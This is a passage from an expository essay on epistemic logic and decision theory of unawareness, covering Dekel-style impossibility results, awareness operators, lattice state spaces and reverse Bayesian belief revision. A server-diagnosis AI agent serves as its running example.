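| Plausibility | *U*(*E*) ⊆ ¬*K*(*E*) ∩ ¬*K*¬*K*(*E*) | An agent that is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it. |
| KU introspection | *K*(*U*(*E*)) = ∅ | An agent never knows, of a specific event, that it is unaware of that event. |
| AU introspection | *U*(*E*) ⊆ *U*(*U*(*E*)) | An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it. |
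| Necessitation | *K*(Ω) = Ω | An agent always knows whatever is true in every state. |

Together they leave no room for unawareness:

$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) = \neg K(\Omega) = \varnothing$$

The argument first uses AU introspection, then applies plausibility to the event *U*(*E*). KU introspection makes *K*(*U*(*E*)) empty, so its complement is Ω, and necessitation makes ¬*K*(Ω) empty. In the outage, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of clock changes" is true in every state. An agent unaware of clock changes would have to fail to know this, but an agent that satisfies necessitation knows everything that is true in every state, so it cannot be unaware of clock changes.

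Dropping necessitation doesn't help if the model keeps another usual assumption, monotonicity, under which an agent that knows *E* also knows any event *F* that *E* implies. The first three steps of the proof still show that an unaware agent does not know Ω. Every event implies Ω, so by monotonicity an agent that knew any event would also know Ω. An agent that is unaware of one thing therefore knows nothing. If the server agent were unaware of clock changes, it could not know that its disk check had passed.

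Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objects that unawareness itself violates necessitation, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the standard model. This objection does not apply to the version of the refutation that uses monotonicity.

Dekel and colleagues give a three-state example that drops both assumptions, in which an agent is unaware of some things and knows others. But in one state the agent knows "*a* or *c*" and does not know "*a*, *b* or *c*". They exclude such cases with a weaker form of necessitation, which requires an agent that is aware of a proposition to know the obvious truths about it, such as "if the disk failed, the disk failed". In a standard model, all these truths correspond to the same event, Ω, so an agent that does not know Ω is unaware of everything. The three original conditions already imply that an agent unaware of even one thing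 does not know Ω. An agent unaware of one thing is therefore again unaware of everything.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions in standard models. The first is that every proposition is either true or false in every state. The second, which they call event sufficiency, is that two propositions true in exactly the same states are interchangeable, so an agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. Each of the two main solutions drops one of these assumptions.

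### Adding an awareness operator

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had published a logic without event sufficiency in 1988, ten years before the theorem. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, a paper that first appeared in 2006, set it out as follows. At each state, the agent has a set of states it considers possible and also a list of sentences it is aware of. The logic has three operators:

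- *K*φ, implicit knowledge: the sentence φ is true in every state the agent considers possible.
- *A*φ, awareness: φ is on the agent's list.
- *X*φ, explicit knowledge: both *K*φ and *A*φ hold.

In version (c), the agent considers two states possible, one with only a disk fault and one with only a network fault. The clock has not changed in either state, so the agent implicitly believes that it did not change. (This belief is false, so *K* here must stand for belief, not knowledge.) The agent's list contains sentences about the disk and the network but none about the clock. The agent therefore explicitly believes that the disk or the network failed, but has no explicit belief about whether the clock changed. An agent that had considered a clock change and ruled it out would have the clock sentences on its list and would explicitly believe that the clock did not change. Assigning a clock change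 zero probability would not distinguish these two agents.

The theorem no longer applies, because awareness is defined over sentences. "The disk failed or it didn't" and "the clock changed or it didn't" are true in exactly the same states, but only the sentence about the disk is on the agent's list. The agent can therefore explicitly know some tautologies and not others.

The list can contain any sentences. A modeller might include whatever the agent has the vocabulary for, or whatever it can work out in a given time. The logic is therefore widely applicable, but it records the agent's unawareness of clock changes without explaining it. Most economists restrict the list by assuming that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of all the basic propositions in it. Elliott thinks this is too strong, because anyone aware of a disk fault would then also be aware of the proposition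 that *some other agent* is aware of a disk fault. An animal might have beliefs without any concept of belief. An AI agent of that kind could be unaware of a clock change and unable to represent, let alone report, its own state of awareness.

### A poorer space for the agent

The other solution drops the assumption that every state determines whether each proposition is true. Dekel and colleagues point out that states in a standard model serve as both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If the agent is unaware of something, its descriptions should leave it out.

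In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2005) model unawareness with many state spaces instead of one. Richer spaces describe the world in a larger vocabulary. The spaces form a lattice ordered by richness, so any two have a least rich space above both and a richest space below both. A projection maps each state in a richer space to its description in a poorer one, leaving out whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express. The states an agent considers possible may all lie in a poorer space than the true state does.

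The outage can be described with a vocabulary of three items: the disk is sound or faulty, the network is sound or faulty, and the clock is normal or has jumped. The full space has eight states, and both the modeller and an engineer who has found the cause use it. The agent in (c) reasons in a space of four states that leaves out the clock. In the true state, the disk and network are sound and the clock has jumped. The projection of this state into the agent's space is "disk sound, network sound".

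The event "the clock has jumped" contains only states that mention the clock, and so does its negation. The agent's four states belong to neither, so from the agent's point of view the clock change is neither true nor false. "The disk is faulty", however, contains states from both spaces. As before, the agent knows an event if every state it considers possible lies inside the event, and here this definition gives the right results. The agent does not know that the clock has jumped. It also doesn't know that it doesn't know this, because the event of its not knowing also contains only states that mention the clock. The same holds at every further level.

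All the conditions of the theorem can now hold together with unawareness. The proof fails at the step where KU introspection made "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the clock change" equal to Ω. In the lattice, this event contains every state that mentions the clock, but not the agent's own four states. The proof then shows only that an agent without the clock in its vocabulary does not know a truth about clocks. Monotonicity does not extend this ignorance to the disk, because "the disk is faulty" includes states that don't mention the clock and so does not imply the truth about clocks. The agent can still know that its disk check passed.

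Version (c) does not quite fit the original model, though. Heifetz and colleagues require knowledge to be true, so the projection of the true state must be among the states the agent considers possible. In (c), the true state projects to "disk sound, network sound", and the agent gives that state zero probability. The agent therefore lacks the concept of a clock change and, as a separate fault, wrongly excludes an outage in which the disk and network both work.

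Suppose we correct only the second fault, so that the agent gives 48% to a disk fault, 32% to a network fault and 20% to both being sound. If the disk check and the network test both pass, with the same pass rates as before, "both sound" rises to about 62% and the disk fault falls to 33%. The agent is still unaware that the clock could have changed, but it now correctly suspects that the cause lies outside the disk and the network. "Both sound" works like a catch-all, and the agent can work out its likelihood because it knows how often sound parts pass their tests. Much of the harm in (c) thus comes from an ordinary false belief. Unawareness explains why the agent cannot name the cause, but not why it became more confident that the disk was at fault.

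*Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) calls awareness *coarse* when an agent misses a distinction between states, as the corrected agent does, and *restricted* when an agent misses some states altogether, as the agent in (c) does.

They also study agents whose vocabularies overlap but are not nested, which a projection from a richer space to a poorer one can't describe. Suppose one agent describes the oil price in steps of 10 dollars, and the other in steps of 100 yuan, worth 15 dollars. "Between 500 and 700 yuan" means between 75 and 105 dollars, which the dollar agent can't express exactly. The widest range it can express within those limits is 80 to 100 dollars, and the narrowest that covers them is 70 to 110 dollars. Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that translations of this kind that meet certain consistency conditions exist if and only if a single state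 space could contain both vocabularies. If the dollar agent has probabilities for its two ranges, they set lower and upper bounds on the probability of the yuan statement, so unawareness can produce the inexact probabilities of version (b).

The same method might partly handle version (d). An engineer could place the agent's claim "the server is down" between "every machine is down" and "at least one machine is down". When half the machines are down, the claim has no definite truth value in the engineer's vocabulary, and describing the agent's "server" in more detail will not give it one.

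### Knowing that something is missing

An AI agent cannot report a possibility that it is unaware of, but it might still usefully report that such a possibility probably exists. Under KU introspection, an agent cannot know that it is unaware of a particular event. It may still know that there is something it is unaware of, and Dekel and colleagues think it quite plausible that Watson could know this.

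Fagin and Halpern's original logic could not express such knowledge. Halpern and Rêgo's paper adds variables that stand for sentences, which allows it to separate two claims:

- *X*(∃*x* ¬*Ax*): the agent explicitly knows that there is some sentence it is unaware of.
- ∃*x* *X*(¬*Ax*): there is some particular sentence such that the agent explicitly knows that it is unaware of it.

The first can be true when the second is false. In the main example, an investor and a broker both know that the Nasdaq share index is more likely to rise than fall tomorrow. The broker also knows that Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's list of sentences does not include the one about Amazon, but it does include "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not". The investor explicitly knows this, but has never thought about Amazon's earnings. The server agent could be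 in the same position if it reported, "An engineer may think of causes that I haven't."

The word "may" in that report suggests uncertainty, which the logic has trouble representing. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) shows that, under the usual assumptions, an agent in Halpern and Rêgo's earlier logic cannot be uncertain whether it is aware of everything. The language is the same in every state, and the list of what the agent is aware of is the same in every state it considers possible. "I am aware of everything" is therefore true in all of those possible states or false in all of them, and the agent is always sure which.

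The solution is to let each state have its own language. The server agent can then consider two kinds of state possible. In one, the language contains only the disk and the network, and the agent's list is complete. In the other, the language contains another proposition that the agent can label but not understand. The choice of label makes no difference to what the agent knows, but the number of labels matters, because an agent can consider it possible that it is missing two things, one that the engineer knows about and one that the engineer has also missed.

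Elliott discusses a similar use of labels. Suppose someone gives the name "Silly" to the proposition with the shortest English expression among those he is unaware of. He can then correctly think, "I am not aware of Silly". This does not make him aware of the proposition, because he doesn't know which one the name refers to. A placeholder therefore lets an agent refer to a proposition while remaining unaware of it.

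Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, reaches what looks like a more pessimistic result. The paper assumes only that whatever an agent knows is true and that its knowledge is monotonic, and it drops necessitation. ¬*K*(Ω) then stands for the agent's lack of knowledge about the full set of states, and Rathke proves that the agent can never know this event:

$$K(\neg K(\Omega)) = \varnothing$$

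The proof assumes that knowledge is true, so *K*(¬*K*(Ω)) lies inside ¬*K*(Ω). Because ¬*K*(Ω) implies Ω, monotonicity puts *K*(¬*K*(Ω)) inside *K*(Ω) as well. These two sets have no states in common, so *K*(¬*K*(Ω)) is empty. Once the agent has learned of a new event, it can know that its earlier knowledge was incomplete, but the same proof applies to its new knowledge. Rathke concludes that a rational agent cannot know whether it knows everything.

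The theorem is weaker than this conclusion. By monotonicity, an agent that fails to know Ω in some state knows nothing in that state, just as in the second version of Dekel and colleagues' theorem. Rathke's result is therefore that an agent that knows nothing does not know that it knows nothing. It does not apply to the investor, who knows a good deal and also knows that something is missing. It also does not show that an agent with complete knowledge cannot know that its knowledge is complete. If *K*(Ω) equals Ω, then *K*(*K*(Ω)) equals Ω too, so the agent knows *K*(Ω) in every state. Rathke argues that the agent could not tell the two cases apart because *K*(¬*K*(Ω)) is empty in both, but this is an interpretation of the model that the theorem does not prove.

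The point about learning is stronger. When somebody tells the server agent about clock changes, it learns that its old list was incomplete, but not whether the new one is complete. Halpern and Rêgo's later logic can represent this doubt, but it does not explain how an agent should come to have it. In their examples, the reason for doubt is that somebody else knows more, such as the investor's broker or the cancer specialist to whom a family doctor refers patients. A record of past surprises can also give a reason, as it did for the catch-all. An agent with no better-informed colleague and no such record would need some sign in its own observations.

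### What the theorem depends on

Elliott agrees that unawareness is real and important, but denies that the theorem stops standard models from representing it. Which of the theorem's conditions an agent can violate depends on what *K* stands for and on when two sentences express the same proposition.

If *K* stands for belief, KU introspection is doubtful. Elliott imagines someone who becomes convinced that the everyday theory of the mind is false and that nobody is therefore ever "aware of" a proposition. This person has thought hard about a particular proposition, and so is aware of it, but sincerely believes that he is not. Elliott then gives a model with three possible worlds, in which an agent can tell the first world from the other two but can't tell those two apart. The agent's beliefs are rational, and the model satisfies plausibility and AU introspection but not KU introspection.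 This matters for the server agent because its state of mind in (c) includes a false belief and so can't consist entirely of knowledge.

If *K* stands for knowledge, Elliott keeps KU introspection and questions plausibility instead. On one common theory, a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Necessary truths are true in every world, so they are all the same proposition. According to KU introspection, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of clock changes" is a necessary truth. So an agent that knows "the disk failed or it didn't" also knows this, although it has never thought about clocks. Plausibility forbids this kind of knowledge. The consequence sounds absurd, but Elliott replies that philosophers who hold this theory already accept that anyone who knows one tautology knows them all, so for them the theorem is "just an old problem dressed up in new clothes".

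*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) also denies that Dekel and colleagues established their claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces may be inadequate for one of them but give simple models of the other two.

Defenders of the theorem can answer the point about belief by restricting the theorem to agents with accurate beliefs about their own awareness. KU introspection then holds for belief too, and the restriction excludes the agent in Elliott's counterexample, who is wrong about his own mind. Assuming such accuracy may be reasonable for ideal agents, but it would be a bold assumption about an AI system.

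They can answer the point about knowledge by rejecting the theory of propositions behind it. An agent without the concept of a clock can't use "the clock changed or it didn't" in its reasoning, which is a good reason to deny that it knows this. The theory also has trouble with mathematics, as Elliott acknowledges. It implies that mathematicians who have spent years trying to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true have known the answer all along, and have lacked only the knowledge that a certain sentence expresses it. Elliott leaves open whether the theory can explain how such people behave, and doesn't expect to persuade readers who already think propositions are finer-grained than sets of worlds.

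The dispute leaves the main claim about unawareness largely intact, because Elliott's own model also represents unawareness separately from belief. The model has a function that picks out the propositions the agent can entertain, and uses it to distinguish everything the agent's beliefs entail from the part the agent could ever use. Elliott mentions that a probabilistic model can do something similar by giving the agent probabilities for only some of the events in the modeller's space. The server agent would then have probabilities for events involving the disk and the network, but none, not even zero, for a clock change. This keeps a single probability function and still distinguishes an agent that has ruled out a clock change from one that has never thought of it. It does not settle what the agent's probabilities should become once somebody mentions the clock.

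## How beliefs should change when a new possibility appears

An engineer asks the server agent whether the clock could have changed. The agent had assigned 60% probability to a disk fault and 40% to a network fault, and must now make room for a third possibility. If unawareness were only a kind of uncertainty, Bayes' rule would apply to becoming aware of a new possibility as it does to other learning.

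Bayes' rule can't do this job. Conditioning, which is updating by Bayes' rule, only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent already has, so all of it stays inside "disk or network". With *D* for the disk, *N* for the network and *e* for any evidence:

$$P(D \lor N) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; P(D \lor N \mid e) = 1 \quad \text{whenever } P(e) > 0$$

The agent's two hypotheses already have all of the probability, so Bayes' rule can't assign any to the possibility that the clock was changed, however strong the evidence is. Suppose the logs contain a line recording that someone set the clock back an hour. If that line had some small probability under the two hypotheses, perhaps as a logging error, the agent will conclude that there was a logging error. If it had none, the probability of the evidence, *P(e)*, is zero, and applying the rule would mean dividing by zero.

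The agent can't keep its old probabilities either. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, explains why with a betting argument that goes back to Abner Shimony. With 60% on the disk and 40% on the network, the agent would pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the disk is at fault, and 40p for a similar bet on the network. While those are the only possibilities, it always gets its £1 back. Once a clock change is also possible, it can lose the whole £1 and can never make a profit.

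### Keeping the old odds

The best-known proposal comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper that they published in 2013. When evidence eliminates a possibility, Bayes' rule scales up the remaining ones in proportion, so the odds among them stay the same. Karni and Vierø run this backwards. A new possibility takes some probability, and the old ones scale down in proportion to make room. For any two possibilities *A* and *B* that the agent already had in mind:

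$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^{+}(A)}{P^{+}(B)}$$

*P* is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and *P*<sup>+</sup> its probability afterwards.

Adding the clock change is an expansion, because if the clock change is the cause, neither the disk nor the network is. If the agent gives it 20%, the disk falls to 48% and the network to 32%, which keeps their odds at 3 to 2. If the engineer then finds that the clock is fine, the agent returns to 60% and 40% by ordinary conditioning.

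A refinement splits an old possibility into more specific ones. Suppose an agent assigns 60% to a disk fault and 40% to a network fault, then learns that a network fault can lie in a cable or in a router. It might divide the 40% into 25% for cables and 15% for routers, but the disk fault has to stay at 60%.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about what an agent prefers. They define each state by the consequence that every available action would have. With two actions (replace the disk, reroute the network) and two consequences (the server recovers, it stays down), there are four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, such as lost data, the state space expands to nine states, five of them new. If it instead discovers a third action, such as resetting the clock, each old state splits in two, making eight.

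An agent can also know about an action and a consequence before discovering that one can lead to the other. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off the patients. They knew about yellow fever, but not that mosquitoes breeding in the water carried it. Karni and Vierø treat such a link as one that the agent could conceive of but had given zero probability. Their rule lets the agent raise that probability above zero, which conditioning never does.

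The agent in their model maximizes expected utility both before and after a discovery, and further assumptions connect the two stages. Under *invariant risk preferences*, the agent's ranking of gambles with known odds over familiar consequences doesn't change. Under *awareness consistency*, if the results of two options match in each new state, the agent ranks them as it did before. Under a parallel assumption for refinements, the agent's preferences about bets on old states carry over to bets on the groups of finer states that replace them.

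Two bets show why the formula holds. One pays 40 units of utility if the disk is at fault, and the other pays 60 if the network is. The agent gives the disk a probability of 60% and the network 40%, so each bet is worth 24 units and the agent is indifferent between them. Neither bet pays anything if the clock changed, so by awareness consistency the agent stays indifferent after it learns about clocks. Then 40 × *P*<sup>+</sup>(*D*) must equal 60 × *P*<sup>+</sup>(*N*), so the odds of disk to network are still 3 to 2. Karni and Vierø prove that an agent of this kind satisfies the assumptions exactly when it keeps the old odds.

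The rule doesn't set a probability for the clock change, so the agent could give it 5% or 95% and still follow the rule. Karni and Vierø reply, correctly, that standard Bayesian theory doesn't supply an agent's prior either. But an agent needs to find a prior only once, while new possibilities can appear at any point in its work. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice of probability.

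### Discoveries that bear on the old possibilities

Awareness consistency is plausible only if discovering the new possibility gives no reason to favour one old possibility over another. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe cases where it does give such a reason. In one, a woman tells her partner that she has to work late, and he then sees her go into his best friend's house. He suspects an affair. Someone then suggests a possibility he hadn't thought of, that the two are planning a surprise party for his birthday, and he becomes less suspicious.

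Suppose he had assumed that the visit was either a tryst, which meant an affair, or a social call, which meant mere friendship, and had given these probabilities of 80% and 20%. He now gives 50% to the possibility that they were planning a party, which would also make them merely friends. The probability of an affair drops to 40% and that of friendship rises to 60%, so the odds of an affair to friendship change from 4:1 to 2:3. This is consistent with Karni and Vierø's theorem, which concerns complete states, because the odds of a tryst to a social call are still 4:1. But it is a counterexample to the broader rule defended by the philosopher Richard Bradley and others, which covers any proposition the agent had in mind.

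Steele and Stefánsson give another case that is a stronger objection to Karni and Vierø's rule. A filmgoer knows that the local cinema is showing either a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, and thinks each genre is 50% likely. Then it occurs to her that the film's language may be easy or difficult. She expects it to be easy because the cinema's owner is simple-minded, and she associates easy language with thrillers. If she thinks easy language is 80% likely, and that 60% of the easy films and 40% of the difficult ones are thrillers, her probability for a thriller rises to 56%. The new possibility is a refinement, so the rule requires her to stay at 50%.

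A defender could reply that she already knew about the owner and was only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had never thought of language as a way for a film to be simple or difficult. She already knew most of what she needed for the inference, and the new distinction supplied the missing step.

In an earlier draft, Steele and Stefánsson tried to save the rule by restricting it to discoveries that are *evidentially irrelevant* to the two propositions in question. A discovery counts as irrelevant to *A* versus *B* if the new possibility excludes both, or if supposing it true leaves their odds unchanged. The restriction correctly exempts the filmgoer, because supposing that the language is easy would change her odds of thriller to comedy.

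### The flat and the coin

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) tests both the original and the restricted rule with two cases of the same form.

In "The Other Tenant", a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room in a flat where his landlord also lives. The guest hears singing in the shower and assigns a 50% probability that the landlord is singing and 50% that Bob is. Bob is the only tenant the guest has in mind, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 50%. Then the guest realizes that there may be another tenant.

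The unrestricted rule fails here because it gives the other tenant a probability of zero. "Bob" and "a tenant" had equal probabilities, so they must stay equal, which leaves nothing for anyone else. Limiting the rule to propositions that exclude each other gives the same result. The landlord and "a tenant" were equally likely and between them cover every case, so each stays at 50%. The landlord and Bob were also equally likely, so Bob stays at 50% too, and the other tenant still gets zero.

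The restricted rule does better. The other tenant's singing would exclude both the landlord and Bob, so those two have to stay equal. It would not exclude "a tenant", so the odds of landlord to tenant are free to change. The guest may therefore adopt any probabilities of this form, where *k* is between 0 and 0.5:

| The flat | The coin | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 − *k* |
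| Bob | Tails, showing a lion | 0.5 | 0.5 − *k* |
| Another tenant | Tails, showing Stonehenge | none | 2*k* |

With *k* at 0.1, the landlord and Bob get 40% each and the other tenant gets 20%. The probability that a tenant is singing rises from 50% to 60%, as it should, because there may be two tenants in the flat but only one landlord.

In "The Other Tails", someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. An onlooker gives heads and tails 50% each and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. The onlooker then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The restricted rule treats this like the flat, because Stonehenge would exclude both heads and the lion. The rule keeps heads and the lion equally likely, so with *k* at 0.1 the probability of tails rises to 60%. But the possibility of a different picture on the tails side doesn't make a fair coin more likely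 to land tails. Heads should stay at 50%, and Stonehenge should take its probability entirely from the lion, which the restricted rule forbids for any *k* above zero.

Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can give the right answer in both cases, since the agent's probabilities before the discovery were the same in both. The difference must come from something those probabilities leave out, and one candidate is how the agent arrived at them. The guest reached 50% by counting the people who might be singing, and the count was wrong. The onlooker reached 50% because the coin was fair, which has nothing to do with the pictures.

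The server agent could be in either position. Suppose it assigned 40% to a network fault when broken cables were the only kind it knew about, and it then learns that routers can also fail. If it took the 40% from records of how often network faults of any kind were to blame, the total for network faults should stay at 40%, as with the coin. If it estimated only how often cables break, the total should rise, as with the flat. The agent can't tell from the 40% alone which of these it did.

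Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes even to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If the singer shouted something that revealed a second tenant, a guest on a first visit to what looks like shared housing would be mildly surprised, while an old friend who knew the flat well would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so Mahtani infers that their different reactions reflect different dispositions towards the idea. On this account, such dispositions also determine how probabilities should change when the idea becomes conscious.

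This account partly reduces unawareness to ordinary uncertainty. If the guest had a probability for the other tenant all along, and the singing brought it to mind, then the guest only needs to condition on the sound. Mahtani accepts that the account may not extend to radically new concepts. The account suits an agent built on a language model fairly well, because the model may give consistent answers about how often clock changes cause outages when asked. An agent whose hypotheses are a fixed list in a program has no such dispositions.

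### Whether a general rule remains

In the published paper, Steele and Stefánsson argue more broadly that no general rule determines which beliefs an agent should keep fixed when its awareness grows. They keep evidential irrelevance only as a suggestion about when the old odds happen to hold. The last candidate rule they consider, *Awareness Rigidity*, fixes only the probabilities conditional on what the agent used to take for granted. The suspicious partner satisfies it, because an affair is still 80% probable given that the visit was a tryst or a social call. But a refinement adds no possibilities outside what the agent took for granted, so in that case Awareness Rigidity forbids any change to the old probabilities, and the filmgoer violates it. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether it holds for expansions.

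They also offer an explanation based on their model, in which a possibility assigns true or false to every basic proposition the agent is aware of. Discovering a new proposition therefore replaces every possibility, and no clear line separates the beliefs that the discovery affects from those it doesn't. Their argument depends mostly on the filmgoer example. The explanation is less convincing than the examples, because an agent can rewrite all its possibilities in a richer vocabulary and still keep every old probability.

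One could try to rescue the rule by splitting each episode into two steps, where the agent first adds the new possibility and keeps its old odds, then changes the odds. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, because nothing happens to the agent that would justify the second step. Mahtani objects more specifically that if the new possibility enters with probability zero, the step that raises it can't be conditioning.

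Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also uses two stages but divides them differently. In the first, *awareness revision*, the agent decides which propositions in its new picture correspond to those in its old one. It assigns probabilities only in the second, *belief extension*, where a reformulated version of reverse Bayesianism applies. Roussos shows that the reformulated rule can handle cases like Mahtani's. The guest in the flat might decide that the old "a tenant is singing" meant "Bob is singing", and keep that as probable as the landlord singing. The onlooker might match the old "tails" with the new "tails" and keep it as probable as heads.

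This avoids the objection that probabilities jump without explanation, because the first stage doesn't involve probabilities. But most of the difficulty is then in the matching, which the agent has to get right before the formula is useful. Roussos proposes that agents match conservatively, keeping any earlier reasoning that the discovery doesn't affect. He works this out only for a special case and calls the proposal partial.

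Pettigrew approaches the question through the arguments for conditioning itself. He takes six of them, all of which support the same rule for new evidence, and adapts each to growing awareness. They no longer agree:

- **Anything Goes.** Some of the arguments ask which plan for changing one's beliefs has the highest expected value. To calculate that, the agent would need probabilities for the ways in which its awareness might grow, and it can't consider one of those ways without becoming aware of it. These arguments therefore impose no constraint.
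- **The Weak Reflection Principle.** Others require the agent's present probabilities to be a weighted average of those it might adopt later. Odd plans pass this test. Someone who gives 50% to "Jan is on the left" could plan to drop to 5/12 on learning that the left has two branches, and to rise to 7/12 on learning the same about the right.
- **Conservatism.** The rest compare possible new beliefs by the agent's old probabilities, which always recommend themselves when there is no new evidence. In a refinement, the agent must then keep every old number. In an expansion, these arguments too impose no constraint.

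Pettigrew thinks Conservatism is too strict. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and assigns a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. If they then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals (who want the state to keep markets competitive), they might reasonably give each of the four positions a quarter, which raises "liberal" from a third to a half. In the coin example, the same counting would give tails a probability of two thirds, so it can be reasonable only where the original probabilities came from counting the possibilities.

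Pettigrew explains that old probabilities have authority over an agent only while it still sees the world through them. A discovery can change how it sees the world, typically because the agent realizes that it would have started with different probabilities had it known of the new possibility. Usually only some of its probabilities lose their authority. For example, learning about ordoliberals may unsettle someone's view of Jan, but not their estimate of how many white rhinos are left. Pettigrew holds that no norm determines when this loss of authority occurs. That may be true of people, but a designer has to give an AI agent some procedure for deciding which probabilities to reconsider.

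Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, a preliminary note dated October 2025, shows how an agent could drop its prior without abandoning the old rule altogether. Schipper's agent has several candidate priors and a degree of confidence in each, and it acts on the one it trusts most. (The selection rule adapts one by the economist Pietro Ortoleva, in which a sufficiently improbable observation triggers the switch. In Schipper's version a new idea is enough.)

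Suppose an agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives a proposition *p* a probability of 1/2, and 10% confident in a rival that gives it 2/3. The agent then becomes aware of a second proposition, *q*, which splits each of its possibilities in two. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the probability of *p* but not how to divide it between *q* and not-*q*, so a prior can be extended in more than one way. If the agent sees ten ways to extend the favoured prior and spreads its 90% evenly over them, each gets 9%. If it sees only one way to extend the rival, that extension keeps the full 10% and becomes the most trusted. The agent moves from even odds on *p* to 2 to 1, although it applied reverse Bayesianism to each prior and to its confidence in them. This can happen however confident the agent was in the favoured prior at the start, provided it sees enough ways to extend that prior.

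The result depends heavily on acting on a single prior. If the agent averaged over its candidates instead, *p* would have a probability of about 52% both before and after. The switch also comes from how finely the agent happens to divide its confidence, which is a poor reason to change its mind about *p*. Schipper says the example can be read either as a critique of reverse Bayesianism or as a generalization of it, and still expects the rule to be valuable in economics.

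### An agent that expects discoveries

In Karni and Vierø's original model, the agent is always certain that its list of possibilities is complete, however often it has been wrong. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a catch-all consequence, *x*, for anything the agent hasn't foreseen. In the paper's example, an established medicine and a new one can each succeed or fail. Adding *x* as a third outcome for each medicine gives nine states, and the agent can fully describe only the four in which neither medicine leads to *x*.

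Economists often infer beliefs from choices, which is difficult when nobody can say what the agent is choosing. Karni and Vierø therefore allow only bets that somebody could settle, such as a promise to deliver "whatever is discovered" in the states where something is discovered. They exclude bets that promise an unknown consequence in a state where none turns up. From preferences over the allowed bets, they derive a probability for each state, including those the agent can't fully describe, and a utility for the unknown. That utility bears on whether confusion calls for different choices.

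An observer could also detect from an agent's choices that it expects surprises. Suppose the agent would rather bet on the new medicine's success than on the old one's, yet chooses to take the old one. These choices would conflict if success and failure were the only outcomes it had in mind, but they make sense if it suspects that the new medicine has side effects nobody has thought of.

When the agent discovers a new consequence, one rule preserves the odds among the states it could already describe. A second rule preserves the odds among the states it couldn't describe, counting each together with all the finer states it has split into. No rule connects the two groups, so the agent's sense of how much remains undiscovered can shrink, hold steady or grow. Karni and Vierø illustrate shrinking with the exploration of the Earth, where each new region left fewer to find, and growing with the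 discovery of DNA's structure, which raised questions nobody had known to ask.

Applied loosely to the server, with 20% for unknown causes at the start, the three outcomes might look like this:

| | Disk | Network | Clock | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 48% | 32% | none | 20% |
| Less seems undiscovered | 48% | 32% | 12% | 8% |
| As much seems undiscovered | 42% | 28% | 10% | 20% |
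| More seems undiscovered | 36% | 24% | 10% | 30% |

The odds of disk to network are 3 to 2 in every row. The first outcome is also what de Canson's refinement view would give, since the clock change there gets all its probability from "other". The last outcome fits an agent that treats the discovery as evidence that its list was poor.

An agent that foresees discoveries may face tighter constraints than one surprised by them. Stefánsson, in a talk based on joint work with Steele, argues that rationality strictly limits how an agent can expect itself to respond to anticipated growth in its awareness. This has some intuitive appeal, because if the server agent expects the next discovery, whatever it is, to make it less confident in the disk, it already has a reason to be less confident.

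### How people revise their beliefs

Experimenters have begun to check whether people keep the old odds. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, studied how participants revise their beliefs about relationships they had already observed. An early version, titled *Reverse Bayesianism*, reported two preregistered experiments with unforeseen events. Participants did not depart systematically from the rule. They also did not seem to expect an unknown event when they had no reasonable way to foresee one, which matches Karni and Vierø's original agent better than the one that anticipates discoveries.

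Later work by Becker and colleagues found that people followed reverse Bayesianism when the new world contained elements of the old one. If a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their old model with a quite different one. This roughly matches the pattern Pettigrew and Schipper describe, in which old odds last only as long as the agent trusts the model behind them. However, finding no systematic departure from the rule is weaker evidence than confirming it, and it does not show whether people are right to keep the old odds, which philosophers dispute.

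The rule assumes, among other things, that people's attitudes to risk stay the same when they discover a new possibility. Evidence for this is mixed. Karni and Vierø mention an experiment by Ma and Schipper that could not reject the assumption, and another by Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov in which people's attitudes to risk changed after they had dealt with a poorly understood environment. Ma and Schipper suggest that participants in the second experiment still suspected further surprises, so their choices may have reflected their feelings about the unknown. Schipper points out that his experiment with Ma only added outcomes to some lotteries, which is a much smaller change than a discovery that alters how someone sees the world.

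### Extending an AI agent's list while it runs

An AI agent may gain hypotheses in the middle of a task, from a user, from another program or from its own search. Keeping the old odds is then a sensible default if the newcomer has no bearing on them, but it leaves a good deal undecided. Suppose the engineer mentions the clock after the disk check and the network test have both passed, when the agent has 86% on the disk and 14% on the network. The engineer suggests 20% for a clock change. The agent could use that number in two ways:

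| | Disk | Network | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
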